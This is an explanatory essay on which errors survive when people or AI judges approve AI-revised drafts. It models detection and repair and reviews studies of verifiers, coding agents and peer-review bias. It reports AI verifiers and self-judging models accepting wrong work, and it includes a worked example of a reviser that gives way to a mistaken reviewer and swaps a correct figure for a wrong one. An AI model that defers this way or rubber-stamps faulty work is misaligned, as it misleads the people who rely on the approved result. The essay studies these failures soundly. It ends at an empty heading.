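# Which errors survive when people and AI revise a draft until the reviewer is satisfied

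## How a revise-until-approved loop works

An approval loop is a cycle of draft, review and revision that ends when the reviewer is satisfied. For example, a person asks an AI system for a report, a program or a slide deck, reads the result, says what is wrong with it, and gets a new version to review. Editors and authors have long worked this way, as have designers and their clients, but AI has made the revisions quick. In *SWE-chat*, a large collection of real programming sessions, a typical turn of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasts about 20 seconds (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), so reading the result properly can easily take longer than producing it.

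The reviewer is the person whose approval ends the loop, or a model standing in for that person. Writers on AI safety call this role the overseer. The reviser is the AI system that changes the draft in response to the reviewer's comments, and it usually wrote the draft too. A surviving error is an error still present in the approved version. A false acceptance, which some papers call a false positive, is the approval of a draft that is wrong.

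By the end of the loop, the reviser has done its best to fix every fault the reviewer noticed and cared enough to mention. The other faults remain, unless a revision removes them by accident.

### One round, step by step

For example, a transport officer in a mid-sized city needs a one-page memo for the council on free bus travel for under-18s. The officer gives an AI system the topic, the length and a few notes, and it produces a draft that reads well but contains four errors.

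| Error in the draft | What it takes to notice it | The officer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| "Ridreship" for "ridership" | Reading the line | Asks for a correction |
| 40,000 residents under 18, when the true number is 31,000 | Knowing the number or looking it up | None: the officer also believes it is 40,000 |
| A ministry evaluation from 2021 that does not exist | Searching for the document | None: the officer does not open the references |
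| "All six cities that still run free youth fares have gained passengers, so free fares raise ridership" | Asking which cities are missing from the list | None: the sentence sounds right |

The last of these has a flaw that is easy to miss. It covers only cities that "still run" the scheme, which leaves out any that ended it because free fares brought in no passengers. The six that remain would look like a success even if the policy did nothing on average.

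After the memo is drafted, the officer compares it with what they remember, expected and asked for, because they don't have the facts about the bus system at hand. The officer then has to put any complaints into words. This officer asks for three changes: fix the typing mistake, move the recommendation to the top, and make the tone less stiff. Only the first concerns an error in the table.

The reviser then produces a new version. The reviser may do all or only half of what the comments ask, and may also change other sentences, so the new draft can contain errors that the old one did not. The officer inspects it again, perhaps reading the whole page or only the places that should have changed, and asks for a shorter opening sentence. After reading the third version, the officer has nothing to add and writes "looks good", which ends the work.

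The approved memo is better than the first draft because it has a clearer order and one error fewer. The first draft had four errors, including three that the officer would not catch, and those three are the ones that remain.

### Models in the reviewer's place

When a model acts as the reviewer, the rule for stopping has to be explicit. *ACE* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a slide editor that copies how designers work on a template, where they edit, inspect the result, and repeat until satisfied. After each edit, a judge model receives the user's instruction and a list of the differences between the original deck and the new one. It returns a score from 0 to 5 and a written criticism, which becomes the next instruction. The loop stops when the score reaches 4, or after three rounds.

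In one case, the task was to apply the first slide's layout to slides 2 to 9. The first attempt got the background and header right, but it left old footer text in place and some of the content did not fit. It scored 3. The second attempt removed the footers and refitted the content. It scored 4, and the loop ended. Two thirds of all cases stopped after a single pass.

In this loop, a draft is approved when it gets four points out of five from a judge that has no correct answer to compare it with. Jang and colleagues tested whether people would approve too, using 26 raters who did not know which system had made which deck. The raters preferred the self-corrected decks 81% of the time, so the loop does improve the work. When they had a clear preference, they agreed with automatic judges in 76 to 80% of cases, so they would have reversed at least a fifth of those verdicts.

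Approval also shapes models before anyone uses them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The ratings usually come from many comparisons between alternative answers to the same request.

A reward model learns to predict those human ratings. RLHF trains the AI to raise the predicted rating, because people could not rate every output that training produces.

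A critic is a model that points out faults in a draft to help the reviewer or the reviser. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that do research, describes a critic that caught an error similar to the memo's invented source. An agent had cited a textbook chapter, but the file it had saved as evidence was a copy of a university school's home page.

### What approval can mean

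When the officer writes "looks good", they may mean that the memo is correct, that they read it and found no errors, or that another half hour of checking would not be worth the time. A councillor who receives the memo cannot tell which the officer meant without asking what the officer did before approving it, for instance whether anybody looked up the number of under-18s.

Users can give the same approval after very different amounts of checking. Claude Code asks users to approve certain commands before it runs them, and it also asks them to approve plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans. Part of the gap may arise because plans contain more to object to and most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic thinks many users approve the prompts by reflex. It had a reason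 to favour this explanation, because it was arguing for a feature that replaces those prompts, but the explanation is plausible.

The results in SWE-chat are similarly ambiguous. Developers kept 65% of the lines the agent produced in sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the code they finally saved to the project, compared with 56% in sessions where person and agent both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues leave open whether the higher figure reflects code that better matched what developers wanted or less scrutiny. Another of their measurements gives some support to less scrutiny, since an automatic scanner found that code from the agent-written sessions introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line. However, the projects may have differed in other ways.

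### Other ways to end a loop

A loop can stop when the work passes a test. Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A pass shows how the program behaves on those inputs, but little about how it behaves on others. A proof checker is a stricter test. This program verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, so its verdict doesn't depend on a reader's attention or trust. However, it cannot establish that the formal statement expresses what its author meant.

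A round limit or a deadline ends the work regardless of its quality. Loops often combine such limits with other rules. ACE stops after at most three rounds and releases the deck even if it never reached a score of 4. Li and colleagues had an agent build and revise a set of test tasks for other AI agents over ten rounds. The agent's own reference solution had to score at least 0.9 out of 1 before a version could go to five model judges. The next version could normally build on that one only if the judges passed it.

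A simple automatic check could compare the memo's words with a spelling list and look up every reference in a library catalogue. It would find the typing mistake and the invented evaluation, which the officer missed. It would miss the wrong population figure unless someone had supplied the right one, and it couldn't assess where the recommendation belongs. The advantage of stopping when the reviewer is satisfied is that a reviewer can object to things nobody thought to specify in advance, but the standard then exists only in the reviewer's head and can shift from one round to the next.

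### What counts as an error, and by whose standard

The memo's population figure and its ministry evaluation are factually wrong, whatever the officer thinks. The inference about the six cities is also an error, in a looser sense. Free fares may well raise ridership, but the memo's evidence does not support that conclusion.

Stated requirements are another standard. The officer asked for one page, so a two-page memo would be wrong even if every sentence in it were true. A draft can also be judged by whether it meets the needs of the people who will use it. The councillors have to vote on the scheme and need to know what it costs each year. The officer never asked for a cost estimate, so omitting it breaks no instruction and misstates no fact, but it leaves the councillors without information they need for the vote.

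These standards can conflict. If the first draft had given the correct figure of 31,000, the officer would have objected and had it changed to 40,000.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, make a related distinction between instructions (what a developer explicitly asks for) and intentions (what the developer actually wants). In one of their examples, a developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built an endlessly scrolling page. They extracted 16,118 episodes in which developers visibly pushed back. In 38% the agent had violated an explicit constraint, in 27% it had misread the developer's intent, and in 18% the code was faulty (an episode could fall into more than one category). They left out interests and values because chat logs give no reliable evidence of them. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this kind of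 data about people in the councillors' position.

Reviewers can also object to a draft for reasons other than factual or technical errors. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examines 306 AI-written bug fixes that developers rejected. The most common reasons concerned relevance, followed by faulty implementation.

### How often people accept or correct AI work

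The best numbers come from programming, where the tools keep logs. SWE-chat is a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users pushed back in about 46% of their prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Including interruptions raises the figure to 50%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

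The remaining half, labeled "no pushback", includes new tasks and ordinary questions as well as approval. A model assigned the labels, and it matched the human verdict on pushback for 79% of a sample of 100 prompts, so the true rate could be some points higher or lower. The users are open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, and sessions whose output they abandoned may be missing from the data. The rates are also per turn, so they don't show what share of finished pieces of work went through without a correction.

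Li and colleagues use simulated users to train agents. The simulator's prompt sets targets of no pushback in about 55% of turns, a correction in about 30% and a failure report in about 7%, with an occasional rejection or change of mind. An automatic optimiser shaped the prompt, keeping a rewording when a judge model rated the simulated replies closer to what real SWE-chat users had written next. The targets' agreement with Baumann and colleagues' figures is therefore not independent confirmation. To imitate an ordinary user, the simulator is also told to keep most messages under 20 words and, after a plausible claim of success, to "not start a new audit without a reason".

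When something goes wrong, it mostly gets fixed only after the user complains. Tang and colleagues, whose 20,574 sessions include an early release of SWE-chat, found a visible resolution in only 9% of their episodes, and 91% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the developer. The other episodes did not all end badly, because a developer who rewrites the code by hand leaves no trace in the chat.

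There is less evidence outside programming. Anthropic (2026) studied 9,830 multi-exchange conversations with its Claude models. In 86% of them, the user built on earlier answers to refine the work instead of accepting the first response. The sample excluded short chats, so the share for all use must be lower. When the conversation produced a document, a program or something similar, users refined more often, but they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or point out missing context (by 5.2 points). Some may have checked the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague.

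A user's silence is a poor sign that an AI's answer is correct. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled about 63,000 of them as containing a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Most of the conversations were a single request, so the user had no later message in which to complain. In conversations with several turns, which are closer to an approval loop, that share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also ran 2,000 of the single requests through newer models and found far fewer failures, though most were still invisible by their definition. No user read the new answers, so the invisibility of those failures is weak evidence about what people today would let pass.

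## What stopping on approval does to the mix of errors

An error leaves the draft when the reviewer notices it and objects, and the next revision removes it. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the reviewer notices the error and objects in a given round. The repair probability, r, is the chance that a revision removes an error the reviewer has objected to. The value of d depends on the reviewer as much as on the error. For the transport officer, the misspelt "ridership" might have a d of 0.9, while the wrong population figure has a d of 0 because the officer believes it too.

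In each round, then, an error disappears with probability dr and stays with probability 1 − dr. If these chances are the same in every round, and what happens in one round has no influence on the next, the error survives n rounds with probability

(1 − dr)^n.

Suppose a first draft has thirty errors. Ten are easy for this reviewer to catch (d = 0.6), ten are harder (d = 0.2) and ten are very hard (d = 0.02). The reviser fixes every error the reviewer raises, so r = 1. The table shows the rounded average number of errors left.

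| Rounds | d = 0.6 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.02 | Total | Share with d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 21.8 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 17.6 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 13.6 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 88% |

Four rounds of revision remove more than half of the errors in the draft. The number of errors of the hardest kind falls only slightly, so their share rises from a third of all errors to 68%.

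The reviewer's corrections are a poor guide to the errors that remain. Four rounds remove 16.4 errors, and fewer than one of these (about 5%) is of the hardest kind, yet most of the remaining errors are of that kind. Someone who guessed at the remaining errors from the corrections would expect a few more typing mistakes.

Detection and repair enter the formula only as a product, so a reviser that fixes half of what the reviewer raises has the same effect as a reviewer who notices half as much. With r = 0.5, four rounds leave 18.6 errors instead of 13.6, and the hardest kind makes up 52% of them. Poor repair leaves more errors but a less lopsided mix, because more of the easy ones remain.

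### When revisions add errors

Revisions sometimes add errors, though the table assumes they never do. This happens in human work too. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) reports that one in seven corrections to software in an IBM study was itself faulty. The new-error rate, v, is the average number of errors of a given kind that each revision adds.

If a draft has x errors of some kind, and each round catches a fraction d of them, repairs a fraction r of those caught, and adds v new ones, the next version has (1 − dr)x + v errors on average. This average settles at v/(dr), where each round removes as many errors as it adds. With v = 0.5 for each kind and perfect repair (r = 1), it settles at about 0.8 errors when d = 0.6, 2.5 when d = 0.2, and 25 when d = 0.02.

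The example began with ten errors of the hardest kind, well under 25, so their number now grows from the first revision, reaching 11.2 after four rounds and 15 after twenty. The total number of errors falls at first, because revision removes the easy ones quickly, and is lowest at about 16.8 after eight or nine rounds. Each later round raises the total slightly. In the long run the draft has 28.3 errors, nearly as many as at the start, and 88% of them are of the hardest kind.

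The reviewer could not see this happening. Once the number of errors of each kind in the draft levels off, the reviewer finds half an error of each kind per round on average, the same rate at which revisions add them. The comments would therefore contain equal numbers of the three kinds, even while the draft held thirty times as many errors of one kind as of another.

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same balance to whole drafts that are either right or wrong. If a revision turns a wrong draft right with probability α and a right one wrong with probability β, the share of right drafts moves towards α/(α + β). Another round helps only if the draft's chance of being right is below that level. The researchers forced small models through five rounds of repair on school mathematics problems. The share of correct solutions rose from 74% to 87.5% in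 a favourable setting, but fell from 70% to 12% in a stress test with a deliberate mismatch in the prompts. The stress test shows that the number of rounds alone is a poor guide to quality, though it doesn't estimate how much damage revision ordinarily does.

### The look that ends the loop

So far the number of rounds has been fixed in advance. An approval loop ends the first time the reviewer reads the draft and raises no objection, so the number of rounds depends on what the reviewer happens to notice.

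Suppose that a draft has four independent errors, each with d = 0.2. The reviewer misses all four, and so approves the draft, on the first look with probability 0.8^4, or 41%. If the reviewer finds any errors, the reviser fixes them and the reviewer looks again, but is now more likely to find none because fewer remain. On average, 2.8 of the four errors remain in the approved version. Requiring two clean looks in a row would reduce the average to 1.8.

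A reviewer is unlikely to approve the first version of the thirty-error draft, because they will probably notice some of the easy errors. After four rounds the easy errors are gone, and the fifth review finds nothing about 30% of the time, assuming that every error found is fixed and no new ones are introduced. A draft approved at that point still has about 13 errors.

In *Stopping rules for proofreading*, Ferguson and Hardwick (1989) studied a proofreader who is penalized for each reading and for each misprint missed. In one of their models, the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at some average rate. If the proofreader knows that rate and the detection probabilities, the best rule is to fix the number of readings beforehand and ignore what they turn up. This is because the number of misprints found and the number left are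 statistically independent in this model, so a clean reading is no more reassuring than one that found six misprints. Most reviewers don't know how many errors to expect, so for them a clean reading is some evidence that the draft was good to begin with. But it is weaker evidence than it feels like, and reviewers who stop on approval rely on it alone.

Repeated review also gives wrong drafts more chances to pass. If a strict reviewer approves only 5% of wrong drafts and the reviser keeps producing wrong ones, the probability that one is approved within ten rounds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, assuming the reviews are independent. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) studies this problem for any loop that uses an easy check in place of a true test that is hard to run. It points out that a check that is reliable on single drafts can accumulate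 false acceptances when the loop uses it repeatedly, especially if the system producing the drafts adapts to the feedback.

Their remedy is to set a threshold for acceptance that accounts for the repeated tries. They use the check's recent scores to compute a number that averages at most 1 when the draft is wrong, so a wrong draft has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100. Accepting only a draft that reaches 100 limits the risk to 1% per round, so over ten rounds the chance that the first accepted draft is wrong is at most 10%. Computing the number requires records of past loops in which someone established which drafts were right. A company that runs the same loop thousands of times could collect such records, but an officer writing one memo doesn't have them.

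### Chance misses and blind spots

An error with d = 0.2 survives the first look four times in five, but it has only a 1% chance of surviving twenty looks. A reviewer who misses such an error has missed it by chance, so it makes sense to look again. An error with d = 0.02 has a 67% chance of surviving the same twenty looks. The reviewer would need 34 looks for an even chance of catching it, and nearly 700 for an error with d = 0.001.

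A blind spot is a kind of error that a given reviewer has almost no chance of detecting, however often they look. The memo's population figure and its invented ministry evaluation are both blind spots for the officer, so ten more readings of the page would leave both in place. Looking up the number of under-18s would take a couple of minutes and raise the detection probability d for the population figure from 0 to nearly 1. Handing the page to a colleague who knows the figure might do the same.

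A reviewer who misses an error by chance and a reviewer who could never have seen it both report no objections, so the two cases can't be told apart from inside the loop. Any quality measure that relies on the same reviewer has the same defect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) gives an extreme case from a training loop, in which the error rate as judged by the checking model stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

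Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Verification Mirage*) tested repeated checking when the reviewer has all the writer's blind spots. They had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. In a five-turn loop that gave the model each verdict and its explanation as feedback, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the question set, ended up wrong but accepted, and 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected.

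Jin and colleagues tested whether the models were simply deferring to the answer in front of them by hiding it and asking the question again. In 79% of cases, the model made the same mistake or one compatible with it, so the second look went wrong because it repeated the first. A person who reviews a machine's draft will share fewer of its mistakes than the machine does, so these percentages don't carry over to people. The mechanism can still apply to them, because the officer who looks at 40,000 for the fifth time is checking it against the same belief that made it look right the first time.

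### What repeated clean looks do establish

Many rounds of review do establish something, and the survival formula shows exactly what. Take an error that was in the first draft, and let r = 1. The chance that n looks miss it and the next look finds it is

d(1 − d)^n.

This is small for an easy error, which an early look would almost certainly have caught. It is also small for a very hard one, which the next look will probably miss as well. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero shows that the worst case lies in between, at d = 1/(n + 1). Putting that value back in gives

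(1/n) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))^(n+1).

The second factor approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, from below as n grows. Therefore, whatever the value of d,

d(1 − d)^n < 1/(en).

The limit is 0.092 after four rounds and 0.037 after ten. If the draft began with N errors, the next look after n rounds will find fewer than N/(en) of them on average. For the thirty-error draft after four rounds, this limit is 2.8, and the true average is 1.2. If the reviser fixes only a fraction r of the errors the reviewer raises, the limit becomes N/(ern), so it doubles when only half are fixed.

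The result comes from software reliability. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, showed that if a program starts with N faults and its developers fix each one when it first causes a failure, the average failure rate after a time t in use is at most N/(et). Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, derived the version for separate tests, which is the bound above with tests in place of looks. The bound appeals to engineers because they can use it without knowing how likely each fault is to cause a failure, although they do need an estimate of N.

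The bound limits the number of errors this reviewer would find by looking once more, but not the number left in the draft. If the thirty-error draft also contained a hundred errors with d = 0, the next look would still find 1.2 errors on average, although 113.6 would remain. So when an experienced reviewer says "I doubt that I would find much more", that may be true, but the councillor may still be wrong to conclude that there isn't much more to find.

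The guarantee also holds only if the work is later used or read in the same way it was checked. Bishop gives the example of a small program with a main part and two branches of equal length. If testers send 99% of the runs down one branch and users later split evenly between the two, the limit on the failure rate rises about seventeenfold, because users now rely on code that the tests rarely reached. Bishop also shows the failure record of a commercial switching device whose reliability dropped suddenly early in its life, and suggests that the move from field trials to full use may have been the cause. An approved memo undergoes a similar change when it goes from the officer to the council. A councillor who knows the census is more likely than the officer to notice some errors and less likely to notice others, and may find one in the first minute.

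### Rarely triggered faults at IBM

The detection probabilities in the thirty-error example are made up, and the result depends on how widely they vary. Data on this variation exist for software. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Ed Adams traced each failure reported in nine major IBM products over several years to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reprint his results, with the faults in eight groups by how often a user would run into them.

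A third of the faults were in the rarest group, where each fault causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. That share varied only between 31% and 34% across products. The two rarest groups together made up 61.6% of the fixes but would account for only 2.9% of the failures a typical user met. The two most frequent groups made up 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures.

These rates allow a more realistic run of the filter. Take a program with 100 faults in Adams's proportions and fix each one the first time it causes a failure. At the start the program fails about once in 14 months. After 500 years of combined use, which 500 customers get through in one year, it fails about once in 28 years. Failures have become 96% rarer, yet 58 of the 100 faults are still there, and the rarest group has grown from a third of them to just over half. (Bishop and Bloomfield's limit allows one failure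 in about 14 years at this point, so it holds with room to spare.)

Adams could count only faults that had caused a failure for somebody, so the true proportion of very rare ones was probably higher still.

For an IBM customer, this was mostly good news. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years does almost no harm in the meantime, and Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from a small number of frequent faults that turned up early. Such a fault does its harm when it causes a failure, which is also when someone can notice it. But an invented evaluation in a memo can mislead the council without any such failure, even if the officer never notices it. So Adams's figures support the claim that repeated fixing leaves mainly the faults that seldom show, but they are not evidence that what remains after a person approves a document is equally harmless.

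### Where the assumptions fail

The formula gives each error its own d, but a common shortcut is to use one average for all of them. In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) criticized an earlier model that did this by assuming a proofreader had the same chance of catching every misprint. Tierney objected that "adn" is much easier to spot than a misspelling in the title of a German mathematics journal, and that a wrong cross-reference to an equation is harder still. If the probabilities differ at all, using their average always underestimates how many errors remain, because the hard errors stay behind and the average d of those left keeps falling. With plausible spreads around an average of 0.75 or 0.9, Tierney found that the true number left after four readings was between about 3 and 22 times the estimate. In the thirty-error draft, the average d is 0.27. A reviewer using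 that average would expect 1.2 errors to remain after ten rounds, when the true average is 9.2.

Independence between rounds is a stronger assumption, and less believable. Suppose that one reviewer in five knows the true number of under-18s. The wrong figure then has an average d of 0.2 across reviewers, and the formula gives it a 41% chance of surviving four rounds. But a reviewer who knows the number will object at once, and one who doesn't will never object, so with a single reviewer the true chance of survival is 80%, however many rounds there are. Averaging over reviewers can make an error that a reviewer will never catch look like one they missed by chance. The bound still applies, since it holds for any value of d, but only because it concerns what the same person would find next.

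Finding one error can also make a reviewer more likely to find others. If a reviewer who finds one wrong reference goes on to check the rest, the reviewer will catch them in clusters, not independently. The chance of missing all of them is then higher than the formula gives, even when the average number found is the same.

The value of d can also change between rounds. It falls if the reviewer gets tired or rereads only the paragraphs that have changed, so late clean looks count for less than early ones. It can rise if fixing the typing mistakes frees attention for the argument. Bishop notes that faulty corrections and changes in use both disturb the smooth decline in software failures and produce a saw-tooth pattern, although the limit should still hold over periods longer than these disturbances. An approval loop of three or four rounds is too short for them to average out. The formula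 is best used to predict the direction in which the mix moves, and its exact numbers apply only when somebody has measured d and r.

### False acceptances in a real loop

In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) had a model revise drafts until a verifier approved them, and had people rate the drafts along the way. The task was to edit diagrams in TikZ, a language for drawing pictures with code. For example, an instruction might ask for a cartoon shark's teeth to be removed, and a model that misreads the code might remove the fins instead. The verifier gave each edit a score between 0 and 1 and written feedback. The loop stopped at a perfect score or after five rounds.

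Reux and colleagues tried 20 pairings of editor and verifier on 100 edits, three times each. Eight people then rated how well each picture followed its instruction, from 1 to 5. Many pictures were duplicates, so ratings of 3,907 distinct items covered more than 15,000 results.

The best verifier reached an F1 score of 0.815. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted edits that were really perfect, with recall, the share of perfect edits that the verifier accepted. Recall was 95% and precision 71%, so the verifier rejected only 5% of the perfect edits, but 29% of the edits it accepted were not perfect. The other simple verifiers also tended to accept too much, and at or near a perfect score they let through the following.

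| Editor | Verifier | Accepted edits that people did not rate perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 24–32% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Gemini 3 Flash | 31–47% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B | 68–72% |

The ranges depend on whether the verifier saw the code, the picture or both. Some of these false acceptances are mild, since an edit that people rated "mostly applied" also counts as imperfect. Only 20 to 24 of Qwen's 100 first attempts were perfect, against about 75 of Gemini's, so a verifier of Qwen's work had many more imperfect edits that it could wrongly accept. But the last two rows have the same editor, so the difference between them must come mostly from the verifier.

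The loop helped Qwen, the weaker of the two editors, get 11 to 20 more edits perfect, and Qwen did best when a Gemini verifier explained what was wrong. Gemini gained only two perfect edits when it checked its own pictures. The largest improvement came from a verifier that gave no explanation, only a score for how similar each picture was to ones that people had already rated perfect. With this verifier, Gemini reached 85 perfect edits because the loop left finished work alone and kept revising the rest.

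Nobody could use that verifier in practice, since it needs the right answers in advance, but it isolates the value of stopping at the right moment. Reux and colleagues also tried the opposite extreme, a verifier that always said the edit was missing and asked for it again. Gemini then did worse than with no loop, as one would expect if forced revisions sometimes spoil pictures that were already right. With a good reviser, then, approving too early leaves errors that further rounds could have removed, and never approving adds new ones.

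The experiment measures false acceptance directly, but it doesn't sort the surviving errors by how hard they are to detect, so it can't confirm the shift in the mix. The one hint of a shift is that Gemini's scores correlated much more closely with human ratings when it judged Qwen's edits (0.71 to 0.77) than when it judged its own (0.17 to 0.46). This could be because Gemini, as the stronger editor, had already avoided the obvious mistakes and left mainly subtle ones. It could also be a statistical effect, because most of Gemini's edits were good and their ratings varied less, or Gemini may have been worse at detecting its own mistakes.

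## Errors that agree with what the reviewer already believes

The memo's wrong population figure is a blind spot for the officer, who believes it too. Belief can also have a weaker effect. A reviewer who likes a conclusion may check the arguments and evidence for it less carefully, which lowers the detection probability d, but not to zero.

A reviewer's mistaken beliefs can also introduce errors into a draft. When a correct statement contradicts one of these beliefs, the reviewer objects, and an AI system that defers to the reviewer replaces the statement with the reviewer's mistake.

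### Planted errors in papers with welcome results

The best measurement of the lighter check comes from medical journals. In a trial published in 2010, the orthopaedic surgeon Seth Leopold and colleagues wrote two versions of a paper about an invented study. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, all the patients in the study had received antibiotics before an operation, and half had received them for another 24 hours afterwards. One of the two treatments worked better in one version of the paper, while neither did in the other. The rest of the text was identical, including five subtle errors that the team had planted.

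The team sent the paper to 238 reviewers at two journals, choosing the version at random, and 210 returned a review. The reviewers knew they might receive a test paper that year, but not that this was it.

| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the (identical) methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

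Dividing the number of errors found by five gives a detection probability, d, of about 0.08 per error for the positive version and 0.17 for the other. The positive result, which was the welcome one, therefore roughly halved d. But the more critical group still missed 83% of the errors, so most errors would have got through whichever result the reviewers saw.

Reviewers have more reason to list a paper's faults when they want to reject it, so some who read the positive version may have noticed an error and not reported it. In an approval loop, the error would stay in the draft whether the reviewer missed it or let it go. A bigger doubt is whether the effect would be as large in other settings. Discover magazine, reporting on a later field experiment on peer review, noted that the few earlier studies with similar designs, including one from 2010, generally found larger effects than the new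 experiment did.

Leopold's team also didn't ask what the reviewers believed about antibiotics, and a positive result may please people who had no view beforehand. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) came closer to testing belief. Mahoney sent a short paper to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that promoted behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for good work, and 67 replied. The paper described an invented experiment on whether children lose interest in an activity once the rewards for it stop, which behaviourists mostly denied. Some reviewers saw data that supported the behaviourist view, and others saw the same curves with the labels swapped. The first group rated the paper's methods 4.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the second group rated the same methods 2.4.

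A typing mistake in the paper let Mahoney measure how often reviewers caught an error, which he had not planned to do. The paper said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table showed twelve children. Of the reviewers with welcome results, 25% pointed out the mistake, compared with 71% of those with unwelcome results.

A third group, which saw no results, caught the mistake 36% of the time. This hints that unwelcome results increase scrutiny more than welcome results reduce it. But each group had only about a dozen reviewers, and the reviewers who saw no results also lacked the table that gave the second clue. The pattern reversed in two more groups, which saw ambiguous data. These reviewers caught the mistake more often when the discussion section supported their view (54%) than when it opposed it (29%).

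Reviewers can also become more generous without noticing fewer errors. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) describes a similar trial with 119 reviewers and five subtle errors. When reviewers could see the prestigious authors' names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% when they could not, but both groups detected the same number of errors. A reviewer who trusts a particular AI system may likewise approve more of its drafts while noticing just as many errors.

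### Believable conclusions and invalid arguments

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested whether people check an argument less carefully when they already believe its conclusion. They gave students short arguments with a definite right answer and asked whether the conclusion followed logically from what they had read. One argument was roughly that no addictive thing is cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes.

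The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, which could all be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" produces an argument with the same flaw but a conclusion few people believe, that some cigarettes are not addictive. The table shows the percentage of students who accepted each type of argument in three experiments.

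| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The students rejected around nine in ten invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable, so they could tell that the arguments were bad. When they believed the conclusion, most accepted the same kind of argument. The instructions in the third experiment stressed that they should say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, and two thirds still accepted invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed.

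Psychologists call this effect belief bias. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a conclusion uncritically when they agree with it and check the logic only when they disagree. They also considered that people may check every argument but misunderstand the task, and think a conclusion follows when the premises merely allow it. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call the first explanation selective scrutiny and the second misinterpreted necessity.

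The difference affects how to improve a review. If selective scrutiny is the cause, making reviewers check the argument will often expose the flaw, but if they misunderstand what "follows" means, they can check carefully and still approve. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) found that a sample of 157 people answered more slowly and less accurately when logic and belief conflicted. The delay suggests that people did some checking, although it might come mainly from valid arguments with conclusions they found hard to accept.

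The memo's sentence about the six cities has the same structure as the cigarette argument. An officer who already thinks free fares raise ridership has little reason to ask which cities are missing, but one who thinks the scheme wastes money might ask at once.

### How a correct figure becomes a wrong one

Suppose the AI system had got the population right. Its draft says the city has 31,000 residents under 18, according to the population register, and would so need to issue 31,000 travel cards. The officer remembers 40,000 and writes that the number looks too low and should be about 40,000.

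The reviser apologises, changes the population to 40,000, and changes the number of travel cards to match. It also removes the mention of the register, which no longer supports the sentence. The officer sees that the new numbers fit each other and the officer's own memory, and approves the memo. The reviser could have answered that the register gives 31,000 and asked where 40,000 came from.

The approved version has two errors on this point, where the first draft had none. Both count towards the new-error rate v. This officer will never object to such errors, so they can only accumulate, up to the number of the officer's false beliefs that the draft touches on. To anyone who reads the exchange later, it will look like an attentive officer correcting an AI system.

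The correct figure was vulnerable because the officer would have objected to it in every round. If the reviser gives way to 15% of such objections, independently each time, the chance that it gives way within four rounds is 1 − 0.85^4, or 48%. Each further objection makes a true statement less likely to survive, just as each further check makes an error less likely to survive. The officer could also change their mind, but that is more likely if the reviser defends the figure and names its source.

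### How often models give way

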